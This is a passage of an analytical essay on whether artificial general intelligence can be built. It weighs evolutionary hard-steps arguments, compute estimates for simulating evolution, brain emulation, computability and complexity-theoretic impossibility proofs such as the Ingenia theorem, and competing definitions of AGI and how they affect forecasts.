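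Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet changed slowly but keeps some of the luck. In the original model, the last of $n$ hard steps comes on average at $n/(n+1)$ of the habitable period, so an arrival at 0.8 suggests four steps. Watson adds a total delay $\Delta$ during which the planet was not yet ready for the next step. The average time of the last step becomes

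$$\frac{n\,t_h + \Delta}{n+1}.$$

With a delay of 1.5 billion years and a habitable period of 5.7 billion, the best fit falls to between two and three steps. Watson counts the difference between humans and their nearest relatives as one of these steps, because he sees no basic reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. This is a fair reply to Mills and colleagues, because oxygen may explain why humans did not appear a billion years ago but not why nothing like us appeared among the dinosaurs.

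For AGI, the most important question is where in evolution any hard steps occurred. Engineers already have computers, so it hardly matters to them whether the first cell was a fluke. A hard step in the last few million years would be more worrying, but even that might have depended more on hands, diet or social life than on anything a programmer has to reproduce.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that the two hardest steps were the genetic code and symbolic language. In both cases, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two have to emerge together. If they are right about language, human intelligence was hard to evolve for a reason that concerns AI directly. However, engineers don't have to wait for language to emerge again, because they train language models on text that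 people have already written.

### The cost of repeating evolution

If intelligence was not hard to evolve, engineers could in principle produce it by simulating evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take. They counted only the activity of nervous systems because they assumed that engineers could skip the evolution of cells and bodies.

They began with insects, of which there are about 10^19. If each has the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, insects have 10^24 neurons in total. They multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Humans before farming contributed fewer than 10^18, too few to noticeably change the total.

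Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To simulate a billion years in one year, a computer must run a billion times faster than life, which is equivalent to simulating 10^34 neurons at normal speed. The computation needed for each neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model needs about 1,000 operations a second, a realistic electrical model about a million, and the most detailed kind up to 10 billion. Shulman and Bostrom give a final range of 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second. The top of the range follows from these figures, but the bottom looks about a thousand times too low. Even their least demanding models, which simulate groups of neurons together, need about one operation per neuron per second, which would give 10^34. The argument should still be tested with 10^31, since the lower figure is more favourable to it.

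A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the whole project would take between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations. The largest AI training runs of 2025 used a few times 10^26 operations. Runs in 2026 are probably larger, but even a run of 10^28 operations would be 30 billion times smaller than the lowest estimate. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom noted that commodity computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, a century of progress from the best supercomputer of 2012 would end just short of the bottom of the range.

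The computation needed could be much lower, because evolution is a wasteful search for intelligence. It also selects for other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and that they have no good way to tell which. A saving of 25 would bring the low estimate within reach of today's computers, but a saving of 5 would leave it far beyond them. The computation needed could also be higher, since the estimate leaves out the bodies and surroundings of the simulated animals. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the argument from evolutionary algorithms succeeds.

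The gap is a problem for anyone who plans to repeat evolution, but not much of one for AI in general. Companies have built systems that write working software with less than a billionth of the computation in the lowest estimate, by adjusting networks step by step to fit examples that people had mostly produced. So at least some abilities that took evolution hundreds of millions of years don't require a search on that scale. It doesn't follow that the remaining human abilities will need as little computation.

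### Copying a brain

Engineers might also copy a brain without understanding how it works. Chalmers gives this as a separate argument, based on emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

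Chalmers again concludes that AI will arrive before long unless something stops people from using their ability to emulate the brain. Critics have attacked every premise. Some hold that the mind depends on something non-physical, and others that no computer can reproduce human thought. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might behave like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers sets their objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. That is reasonable here because most definitions of AGI also concern what a system can do.

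The second premise, that we will be able to emulate the brain before long, is the one about engineering. Chalmers supports it partly by arguing, as Deutsch did, that computers can simulate any physical process, and partly by citing the general progress of science. The simulation argument does not establish a date, so "before long" depends entirely on progress in neuroscience and computing. Chalmers thought most neuroscientists considered the popular estimates too optimistic.

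Unlike the arguments from evolution, the argument from emulation isn't affected by the selection effect. Even if the brain arose through a one-in-10^1000 accident, it now exists, so people can study it and try to copy it without needing the same luck.

In 1950 Turing described a small program he had written for a computer at Manchester, which answered any sixteen-digit number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to an untried number, and he thought that even a thousand years might not be long enough. Later writers called this Turing's wager and applied it to the brain. They argue that if nobody can infer a short program from its behaviour, nobody will infer a mathematical model of something as complicated as a brain.

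Turing offered the wager as a reply to people who said that human behaviour follows no laws because nobody had found any, not as an argument against thinking machines. It is a strong objection to reconstructing a particular person's brain from that person's behaviour. It is weaker against emulation, because neuroscientists can examine the brain's parts directly. It is weaker still against AGI in general, because a machine can match human abilities without running the same program as any human.

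Examining the brain is slow work, however. In 2009 Henry Markram, who directed a Swiss project to simulate the brain, told a conference that it was "not impossible to build a human brain" and that his team could do it in ten years, but they did not. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 others published one for a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

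An emulation also needs more than a wiring diagram. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not everything about how strongly they affect each other or how those effects change as the animal learns. Biologists have had a nearly complete diagram of a roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986, but they have still not produced a simulation that behaves like the living worm in every respect. The possibility of emulation is a good reason to think that people could eventually build AGI, even if evolution produced human intelligence only through extraordinary luck, but it does little to support a forecast that they will build it within three, five or ten years.

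## Do theorems about computation settle whether AGI can be built?

Copying a brain depends on slow laboratory work, but some people think mathematics has already established that a computer can do whatever a brain does. Others think mathematics rules AGI out. Both groups can cite sound theorems, but it is hard to draw conclusions from them about a machine that somebody might build.

### The universal approximation theorem

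A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it can turn the brightness of each pixel in a photograph into a score for each animal the photograph might show. The universal approximation theorem, the existence proof mentioned earlier, shows that a simple network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. George Cybenko proved it in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar result the same year.

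The network has one middle layer and computes

$$g(x) = C\,\sigma(Ax + b).$$

Here $x$ is a list of $n$ inputs. The matrix $A$ and the list $b$ turn it into $k$ weighted sums, one for each unit in the middle layer. A fixed function $\sigma$ bends each sum, and the matrix $C$ combines the results into $m$ outputs. Suppose that $\sigma$ is continuous and is not a polynomial. Then for every continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region $K$, and every margin of error $\varepsilon > 0$, there exist $k$, $A$, $b$ and $C$ such that

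$$\sup_{x \in K} \lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert < \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the network's largest error in the region. If $\sigma$ were a polynomial, $g$ would be a polynomial of the same or lower degree, however many units the network had, so it could not approximate every curve closely.

The theorem sets no limit on $k$, the number of units, yet some people infer from it that a large enough network could be intelligent, because intelligent behaviour is a function from what someone perceives to what they do. A lookup table can also approximate any continuous function, if it divides the range of each input into small enough steps and stores an answer for every combination of steps. With ten steps per input, two inputs need 100 entries and 100 inputs need 10^100, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody treats this ability of lookup tables as a reason to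 expect AGI. Real networks often need far fewer numbers than a table would, but engineers learned this by training them.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find suitable values of $A$, $b$ and $C$. Landgrebe and Smith add that it covers only a fixed function on a bounded region, while people's circumstances keep changing. They concede that the theorem shows "representational capacity is not the bottleneck" for neural networks.

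### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

Another argument for AGI starts from physics. It rests on Deutsch's claim that computers can emulate any physical object, which is a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed, in different but equivalent forms, that a simple abstract computer can compute anything a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. Their thesis is about such procedures rather than brains. Deutsch's exact version, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle of 1985, states that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. An ordinary computer cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense Deutsch intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

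Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument from this principle to a simulated brain in three steps:

1. The human brain is a finitely realisable physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system changes over a time $t$ according to $U(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar}$, where the Hamiltonian $H$ describes the system's energy, including how its parts interact, and $\hbar$ is a constant of nature.
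3. By the principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate these changes as precisely as anyone likes.

If the steps are right, nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating a brain, but they don't establish how much computing power or memory the simulation would need. An ordinary computer may need 2^n numbers to record the exact quantum state of n particles, even if each particle has only two states, so 300 particles could need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer avoids this exponential growth, but nobody has built one remotely large enough to simulate a brain.

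Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. That is correct, but AGI requires much less than the full principle. It would be enough if computers could approximate whatever in the brain matters to intelligent behaviour.

Their point that nobody can obtain the necessary equations and measurements is a better reply. For a brain, $H$ would have to cover about 10^26 interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Somebody would also have to measure the initial state of all this, which is hard to imagine. But drinking a cup of coffee disturbs a vast number of those particles and leaves a person about as intelligent as before, so intelligence can't depend on their exact state. The reply therefore rules out a particle-by-particle copy of somebody's brain, but not cruder models.

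Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open world, because it would reproduce only one course of events. This may be true, but a living brain doesn't predict an open world either. They describe intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to unpredictable processes without preparation, and an exact simulation would respond as the brain does.

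### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith base their own case for impossibility on the limits of mathematical models. They argue that computers execute algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so if nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no amount of computation will reproduce its behaviour. They regard a human being in a natural and social environment as a *complex system*, one that keeps evolving, never settles into equilibrium and behaves differently in different contexts. In their view, mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.

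The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process $X$ is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking across all possible cases:

$$\frac{X_1 + X_2 + \cdots + X_k}{k} \;\longrightarrow\; E[X] \quad \text{as } k \text{ grows}.$$

Here $X_1$, $X_2$ and so on are the values that one case takes at successive moments, and $E[X]$ is the average across all cases.

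Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show that the average across many players can differ from what one player gets over time. In each round, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. These factors average 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But anyone who keeps playing will win about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss leave them with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what they had. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5%.

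Suppose many people each start with $100 and play 100 rounds. Their expected wealth is about $13,150, but a player with 50 good rounds and 50 bad ones ends with 52 cents. Only about 14% finish ahead, and a few enormous winners account for most of the average.

The connection with AI is that averages over past data can mislead. Machine learning looks for a program $f$ with a low average error on $N$ examples,

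$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the program's answer to $x_i$ is from the right answer $y_i$. Engineers then rely on the program doing about as well on new cases. This is reasonable if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never meet that condition, so good results in training guarantee nothing about later performance.

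However, a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to model. The rules of the gamble fit in one sentence, and anyone can calculate both averages. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example does not carry over to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. But then the argument depends on how much regularity human behaviour has, and the definition of ergodicity can't settle that. Language is full of recurrent patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith grant that language models are workable partial models that mostly get syntax right. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a machine will fail, since people manage even though they too learn from a past that differs from their future.

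On 9 October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith, who also distrust benchmark scores, predicted that machines would not cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. Later that month, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented an algorithm that one of the company's research models had discovered. The algorithm disproved a hypothesis on which computer scientists had based many other results, so the model is very unlikely to have been repeating something it had read. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics, unlike social life, has fixed rules. That would protect the core of their argument, but they would have to give up the broader prediction.

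### Does AGI need a model of the whole brain?

The impossibility argument also depends on the premise that people can engineer human-level intelligence only by emulating the human "neurocognitive system". William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, rejects this premise in a review of their book. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) says that one system *simulates* another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, and *emulates* it if it also goes through the same steps. For example, two programs can alphabetize a list of names by different methods. For most purposes, AGI needs only simulation. It also doesn't need to match any particular person, because people vary and a machine that performed anywhere within the human range would be enough.

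Landgrebe and Smith maintain that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to work, noting that even partial disturbances, such as intoxication, impair it. This is good evidence that a brain needs its parts, but not that every intelligent machine needs the same ones. Similarly, a petrol car stops when its fuel pump fails, even though electric cars run without one.

Rapaport also asks what kind of impossibility Landgrebe and Smith have shown. One example they give of mathematical impossibility is Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. The proof supposes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith don't derive a contradiction from the existence of AGI. According to Rapaport, they show at most that nobody *currently knows* a mathematical method for modelling complex systems fully.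 They answer that a new method would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, ruled it out. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus. A textbook on complex systems by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves cite, takes the opposite view to theirs and describes such systems as "algorithmic".

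The disagreement is then about how good a model has to be. Landgrebe and Smith write in their book that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks. Rapaport thinks they hold machines to a higher standard than people. In his view, a self-driving car would be a success if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even without proof that it would never have one. People built steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith count as complex systems, without being able to model them completely. Rapaport also suggests that a model has to leave most things out to be useful, because an agent that attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

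Rapaport is right that the proof is missing, but he doesn't show that partial models will be good enough. He asks how small the gap between the model and the world must be, but doesn't answer. In 2023 he thought that statistical language models would not be enough on their own and would need to be combined with other methods, such as explicit reasoning about common sense. So Landgrebe and Smith may still have identified a serious difficulty. Engineers can build systems and test them in unfamiliar conditions to find out whether they can overcome it.

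### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues offer a formal proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to use machine learning to produce human-like behaviour. They assume that her data are perfect, that she can use any present or future learning method, and that a program that does what she wants exists. They call her task *AI-by-Learning*.

Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each example pairs a situation $s$, which she describes with at most $n$ bits, with something that a person might do in it. Out of a set $B$ of possible behaviours, a smaller set $B_s$ is human-like in situation $s$. She has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, such that

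$$\Pr_{s}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \;\geq\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The extra term $\varepsilon(n)$ can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one divided by some power of $n$. For example, if 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like in every situation, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon(n) = 1/n^2$, Dr Ingenia's program would need to succeed 1.01% of the time. She doesn't have to find such a program reliably, as long as her chance of finding one also shrinks no faster than one divided by some power of $n$.

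The proof relies on a second problem, *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Somebody supplies a source of examples, each of which is a string of $n$ bits with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a fast program of length at most $k$ predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length is right with a probability above

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-\delta}}},$$

where $\delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The second term becomes negligible very quickly as $n$ grows, so in this case the programs do essentially no better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which of the two is true. It looks easy because the cases are so far apart, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable.

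Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method $M$ solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem and give its examples to $M$, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that $M$ produces on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". If it doesn't, answer "chance".

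If a perfect program exists, $M$ will almost certainly produce something better than chance within a reasonable number of attempts, and if none exists, it can't. $M$ would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such $M$ exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that scaling up to situations of real-world complexity will take an "astronomical" amount of resources, and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind. They argue that building the mind in pieces would not help, because a quick way to make and combine the pieces would be a quick way to make the whole.

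### Arbitrary data and human data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the University of Toronto computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies a gap in the step where $M$ receives the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Those examples can come from any source that a fast program can sample, but a method might fail on an arbitrary source and still learn well from human behaviour, which is highly structured. People who play chess mostly follow the rules, for example, and the scenes people look at have the structure of natural images. The proof shows only that no fast method learns from *every* such source, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s.

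Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have been doing it since 2012. He notes that the same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the Ingenia theorem, also published a version of Guerzhoy's reply, dated 2026. The theorem requires that a fast program be able to generate the examples, so a defender could say its sources are not completely arbitrary. Guerzhoy answers that many sources meeting this condition still look nothing like human behaviour, including some whose labels come from a cryptographic scrambling function.

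Another defence is that people can carry out algorithms that nobody could learn by watching. For example, a person with a secret list of random numbers could encrypt messages by hand, and no machine could learn to predict the results without the list. But no other person could predict them either, so this failure would not make a machine less intelligent than people. Guerzhoy thinks that a repaired proof would need both an example of unlearnable behaviour that matters and a precise definition of "human-like".

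A repaired proof would face a further obstacle, *inductive bias*, which Guerzhoy discusses. Every learning method favours some patterns over others, and a method that favours the right ones can learn quickly where a blind search would fail. For any single computable pattern of behaviour, there is even a method that succeeds at once, because it ignores the examples and prints the right program. This doesn't help an engineer, since nobody knows the right program for human behaviour, but it means that a hardness theorem of this kind must cover a range of possible sources, not human behaviour alone. Children learn to behave like other people within about twenty years, presumably helped by brains that evolved for the task.

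Van Rooij and colleagues also infer from the theorem that the AI systems people build in practice fail to meet even its low standard of doing better than chance. Current language models seem to contradict this, since they routinely give replies a person might give, which a random string of letters would almost never be. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that the likeness breaks down under rigorous tests. Such tests do find mistakes that people would not make, but that is a much weaker finding than performance no better than chance.

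Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. His objection implies that van Rooij and colleagues have proved a result about learning in general, but not about AGI.

### From "NP-hard" to "astronomical"

Even if somebody repaired the proof, it might not follow that AGI would take astronomical resources. In the Ingenia theorem, "intractable" means NP-hard, a term that depends on the difference between finding a solution and checking one. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the possible groups.

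P is the class of tractable problems, and NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different. If they are, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time solution. The argument needs a similar unproved assumption to cover methods that make random choices, as learning methods usually do.

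Even if both assumptions are true, they imply only that the number of steps required eventually outgrows every polynomial. Both $n^{\log_2 n}$ and $2^n$ do so, but they differ greatly in size. For $n = 100$, the first is about 20 trillion, and a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would complete that many in a tiny fraction of a second. The same machine would take about 40,000 years to complete $2^n$ steps.

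Until October 2026, people usually expected the longer sort of running time because of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem whose input is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the $n$ variables satisfies every condition. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c > 0$.

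The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own the next day. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm handles $n$ variables and $m$ conditions in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \; 2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

As $n$ grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of $n$, so it eventually falls below $cn$ for any fixed $c$.

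The Ingenia theorem is as valid as before, because the reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning does not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis and P versus NP remains open. But the standard justification for reading "NP-hard" as "takes exponential time" is gone. An NP-hard learning problem might still take exponential time, though showing this now requires a separate argument.

OpenAI's algorithm does not make hard problems easy in practice. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm does no better than trying every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. No computer could store an input of that size. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use.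 Those programs routinely solve large problems from chip design, even though 3-SAT is NP-hard, because engineers' problems are rarely the worst cases.

Mathematics is an even better example of how a task can be intractable in general but solvable in many of the cases people care about. If P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal one. Nobody has shown that P equals NP, but AI systems now find proofs of important open problems. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI filling in the details of his informal proofs was a distant dream. He had not imagined that within five years it would find the proofs itself. Apart from breaking codes, he now has trouble thinking of practical problems that would still require P to equal NP.

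The refutation is also a reminder that belief in hardness rests partly on people's failure to find fast algorithms. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives this as its first reason for thinking that P and NP differ: many people have tried and failed to solve problems such as 3-SAT quickly. The post notes that this is not mathematical evidence, and offers as a more compelling reason that a fast solution to 3-SAT would bring fast solutions to everything in NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so its failure should only slightly reduce confidence that P and NP differ.

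Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that assuming P and NP differ may beg the question for someone who thinks that people are purely physical. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P and NP differ than accept the unlikely event, though he acknowledges that an observation selection effect could explain it. It is easier to avoid the dilemma by denying that the task was intractable, since evolution never had to learn from arbitrary data.

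### Using theorems in a forecast

Existence theorems are about whether AGI is possible, so they can barely change the forecast of someone who was already nearly sure that it is. A hardness theorem could matter more, because it could lower the chance that a serious attempt succeeds. Suppose someone would give AGI a 40% chance of being built by a certain date if no such theorem ruled it out, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a repaired version of the Ingenia theorem will turn out to apply to human behaviour and rule out success by that date. Their forecast should be 0.9 × 40%, or 36%.

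Ten per cent may be too high, because even a repaired theorem would cover only attempts to learn human-like behaviour from examples of it. Engineers can also write parts of a system by hand, study brains, or let a program practise on problems where a computer can check the answers. AGI also doesn't have to behave like people to match what they can do, just as a chess program can win without playing like a human.

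Guerzhoy's survey of sceptical arguments found that surprisingly many amount to the claim that a machine could represent and run the necessary program but could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. General theorems about existence or worst-case hardness do not settle whether that claim is true. The answer depends on the particular data and learning method, and so far people have found out mostly by trying. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, they will probably do so before anyone proves that one is possible.

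## Does the argument work if the target is not well specified?

A demonstration can settle whether human-level AI is possible only if people agree on what counts as human level. The founders of the field hoped to describe intelligence first and build it afterwards. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They planned to work from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it".

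The conjecture is that people can describe intelligence precisely and that a machine can simulate whatever they describe precisely. By 1955 there was already a good argument for the second claim, but none for the first.

### From a description to a network

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that either fires or stays silent. It fires when enough of its inputs are active to reach a threshold, unless an inhibitory input blocks it. With two inputs and a threshold of two, it fires only if both are active, so it computes "and". A threshold of one gives "or", and an inhibitory input gives "not". One such neuron could control a burglar alarm that should ring if the door is open and the owner is not at home. Any finite rule about yes-or-no inputs is a combination of "and", "or" and "not", so some network of these neurons can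 compute it.

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann concluded that a finite network of idealised neurons can produce any behaviour that people can describe completely and unambiguously in words. Critics of thinking machines had tried to name things that only a living brain could do. Von Neumann saw that describing such a thing exactly would not support their case, because an exact description is enough to specify a network that does it.

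He added that the description might be more complicated than the network, and gave sight as an example. A triangle is easy to define, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides or missing corners, and they notice likenesses between all sorts of other shapes. He suspected that the simplest full account of this ability might be a wiring diagram of the parts of the brain responsible for it. If so, writing a full description before starting to build would be at least as hard as building.

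Von Neumann concluded that an exact description guarantees that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't follow that no such network exists if we lack a description. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone could describe fermentation. So a vague target doesn't make AGI impossible, though it can make forecasts about AGI unreliable.

### When the meaning shifts

Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017), in *Toward the Starting Line*, called "machines with human-like intelligence" a rare case of a simple statement that is very poorly defined. They thought whether AGI is feasible would probably stay "wide open" until people had a clear mathematical understanding of what they wanted. This goes too far, because we can ask whether AGI is feasible under each meaning the term might have. The more serious danger is that someone shows AGI to be possible, or even close, in a weak sense and then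 expects it in a strong one.

Take three meanings. *Test AGI* passes a fixed battery of tests. *Remote AGI* can do any job that a person can do from home on a computer, for no more than the person would cost. *Full AGI* matches people in everything, including bodily skills such as plumbing and surgery. Assume that any system that counts as Full AGI also counts as Remote AGI, and that any Remote AGI would pass the tests. A forecaster might then give these invented probabilities:

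| Meaning | Achieved by 2040 | Achieved by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test AGI | 95% | 99% |
| Remote AGI | 50% | 85% |
| Full AGI | 15% | 70% |

Suppose the forecaster tells a friend that AGI is 95% likely by 2040, meaning AI that passes the tests, but the friend pictures a robot that can do anything. The friend now believes Full AGI is 95% likely, more than six times the forecaster's own estimate, although neither of them has learned anything about AI.

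News can mislead people in the same way. The announcement "we have AGI" may mean only that a system has passed the tests, which she was already almost sure would happen by 2040. Full AGI entails Test AGI, so the formula for learning that something is possible also applies to learning that a system will pass the tests by then. Learning this multiplies her probability of Full AGI by 1/0.95, raising it from 15% to just under 16%. If a system passed the tests much earlier than she expected, that would be further evidence, and she might reasonably raise her forecast by more.

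The table also gives the chance that people will be arguing about whether AGI exists, which is the chance that Test AGI has arrived and Full AGI hasn't. This is 80% in 2040 (95% minus 15%) but only 29% in 2100. Vagueness therefore harms forecasts of when AGI will arrive more than forecasts of whether it ever will, unless progress stops for good after AI meets the weak meaning but before it meets the strong one.

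People are already arguing about whether AGI has been built. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Even a fixed test can leave room for dispute. Astra scored either 63% or almost 100% on one test, depending on the software that connected the model to it.

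*GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on the Chinese news site Huxiu, argues that the dispute over whether AGI has arrived shows that it has not, because nobody would dispute the arrival of a real AGI. This is persuasive for Full AGI but not for weaker meanings, which a system could satisfy while people still argued about the stronger ones. The essay also reports that OpenAI and Microsoft removed a provision from their contract that the arrival of AGI would have triggered, and replaced it with a fixed term. That is sensible when a lot of money depends on a word with no agreed definition.

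### Rival definitions

The term "artificial general intelligence" became popular through a book title. Around 2001, according to Huxiu, researchers wanted a name for a book about machines with general abilities, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, but hardly anyone had noticed. A book title doesn't need a threshold for what counts as general intelligence, and the thresholds that people have proposed since then vary a great deal.

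OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many count as "most". Tom Davidson defines AGI more strictly, as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

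*Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a scale. A general system is "Emerging" if it is at least as good as an unskilled person, "Competent" if it reaches the median skilled adult, and "Expert" at the 90th percentile, with two levels above that. The scale treats breadth separately from performance, so a system can be superhuman but narrow, like a pocket calculator, or general but weak, like an early chatbot.

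*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its standard from psychology. It divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts human intelligence tests to each. Each area is worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious weaknesses in long-term memory. These scores don't measure how close a system is to AGI. A system that was perfect in nine areas but had no long-term memory would score 90%, yet it would be of little use in a job that takes months to learn.

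The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a regular survey of experts that gives the most exact definition. The system must be on sale and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

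| Definition | Compared with | Cost limit | Would one person qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, at most economically valuable work | None | No |
| Davidson | Any human, at virtually any cognitive task | Same as a human | No |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | The median skilled adult, at a wide range of non-physical tasks | None | Probably not |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult, in ten areas of cognition | None | Yes |
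| Forecasting Research Institute | A 90th-percentile professional, in every non-physical occupation | Five times a human | No |

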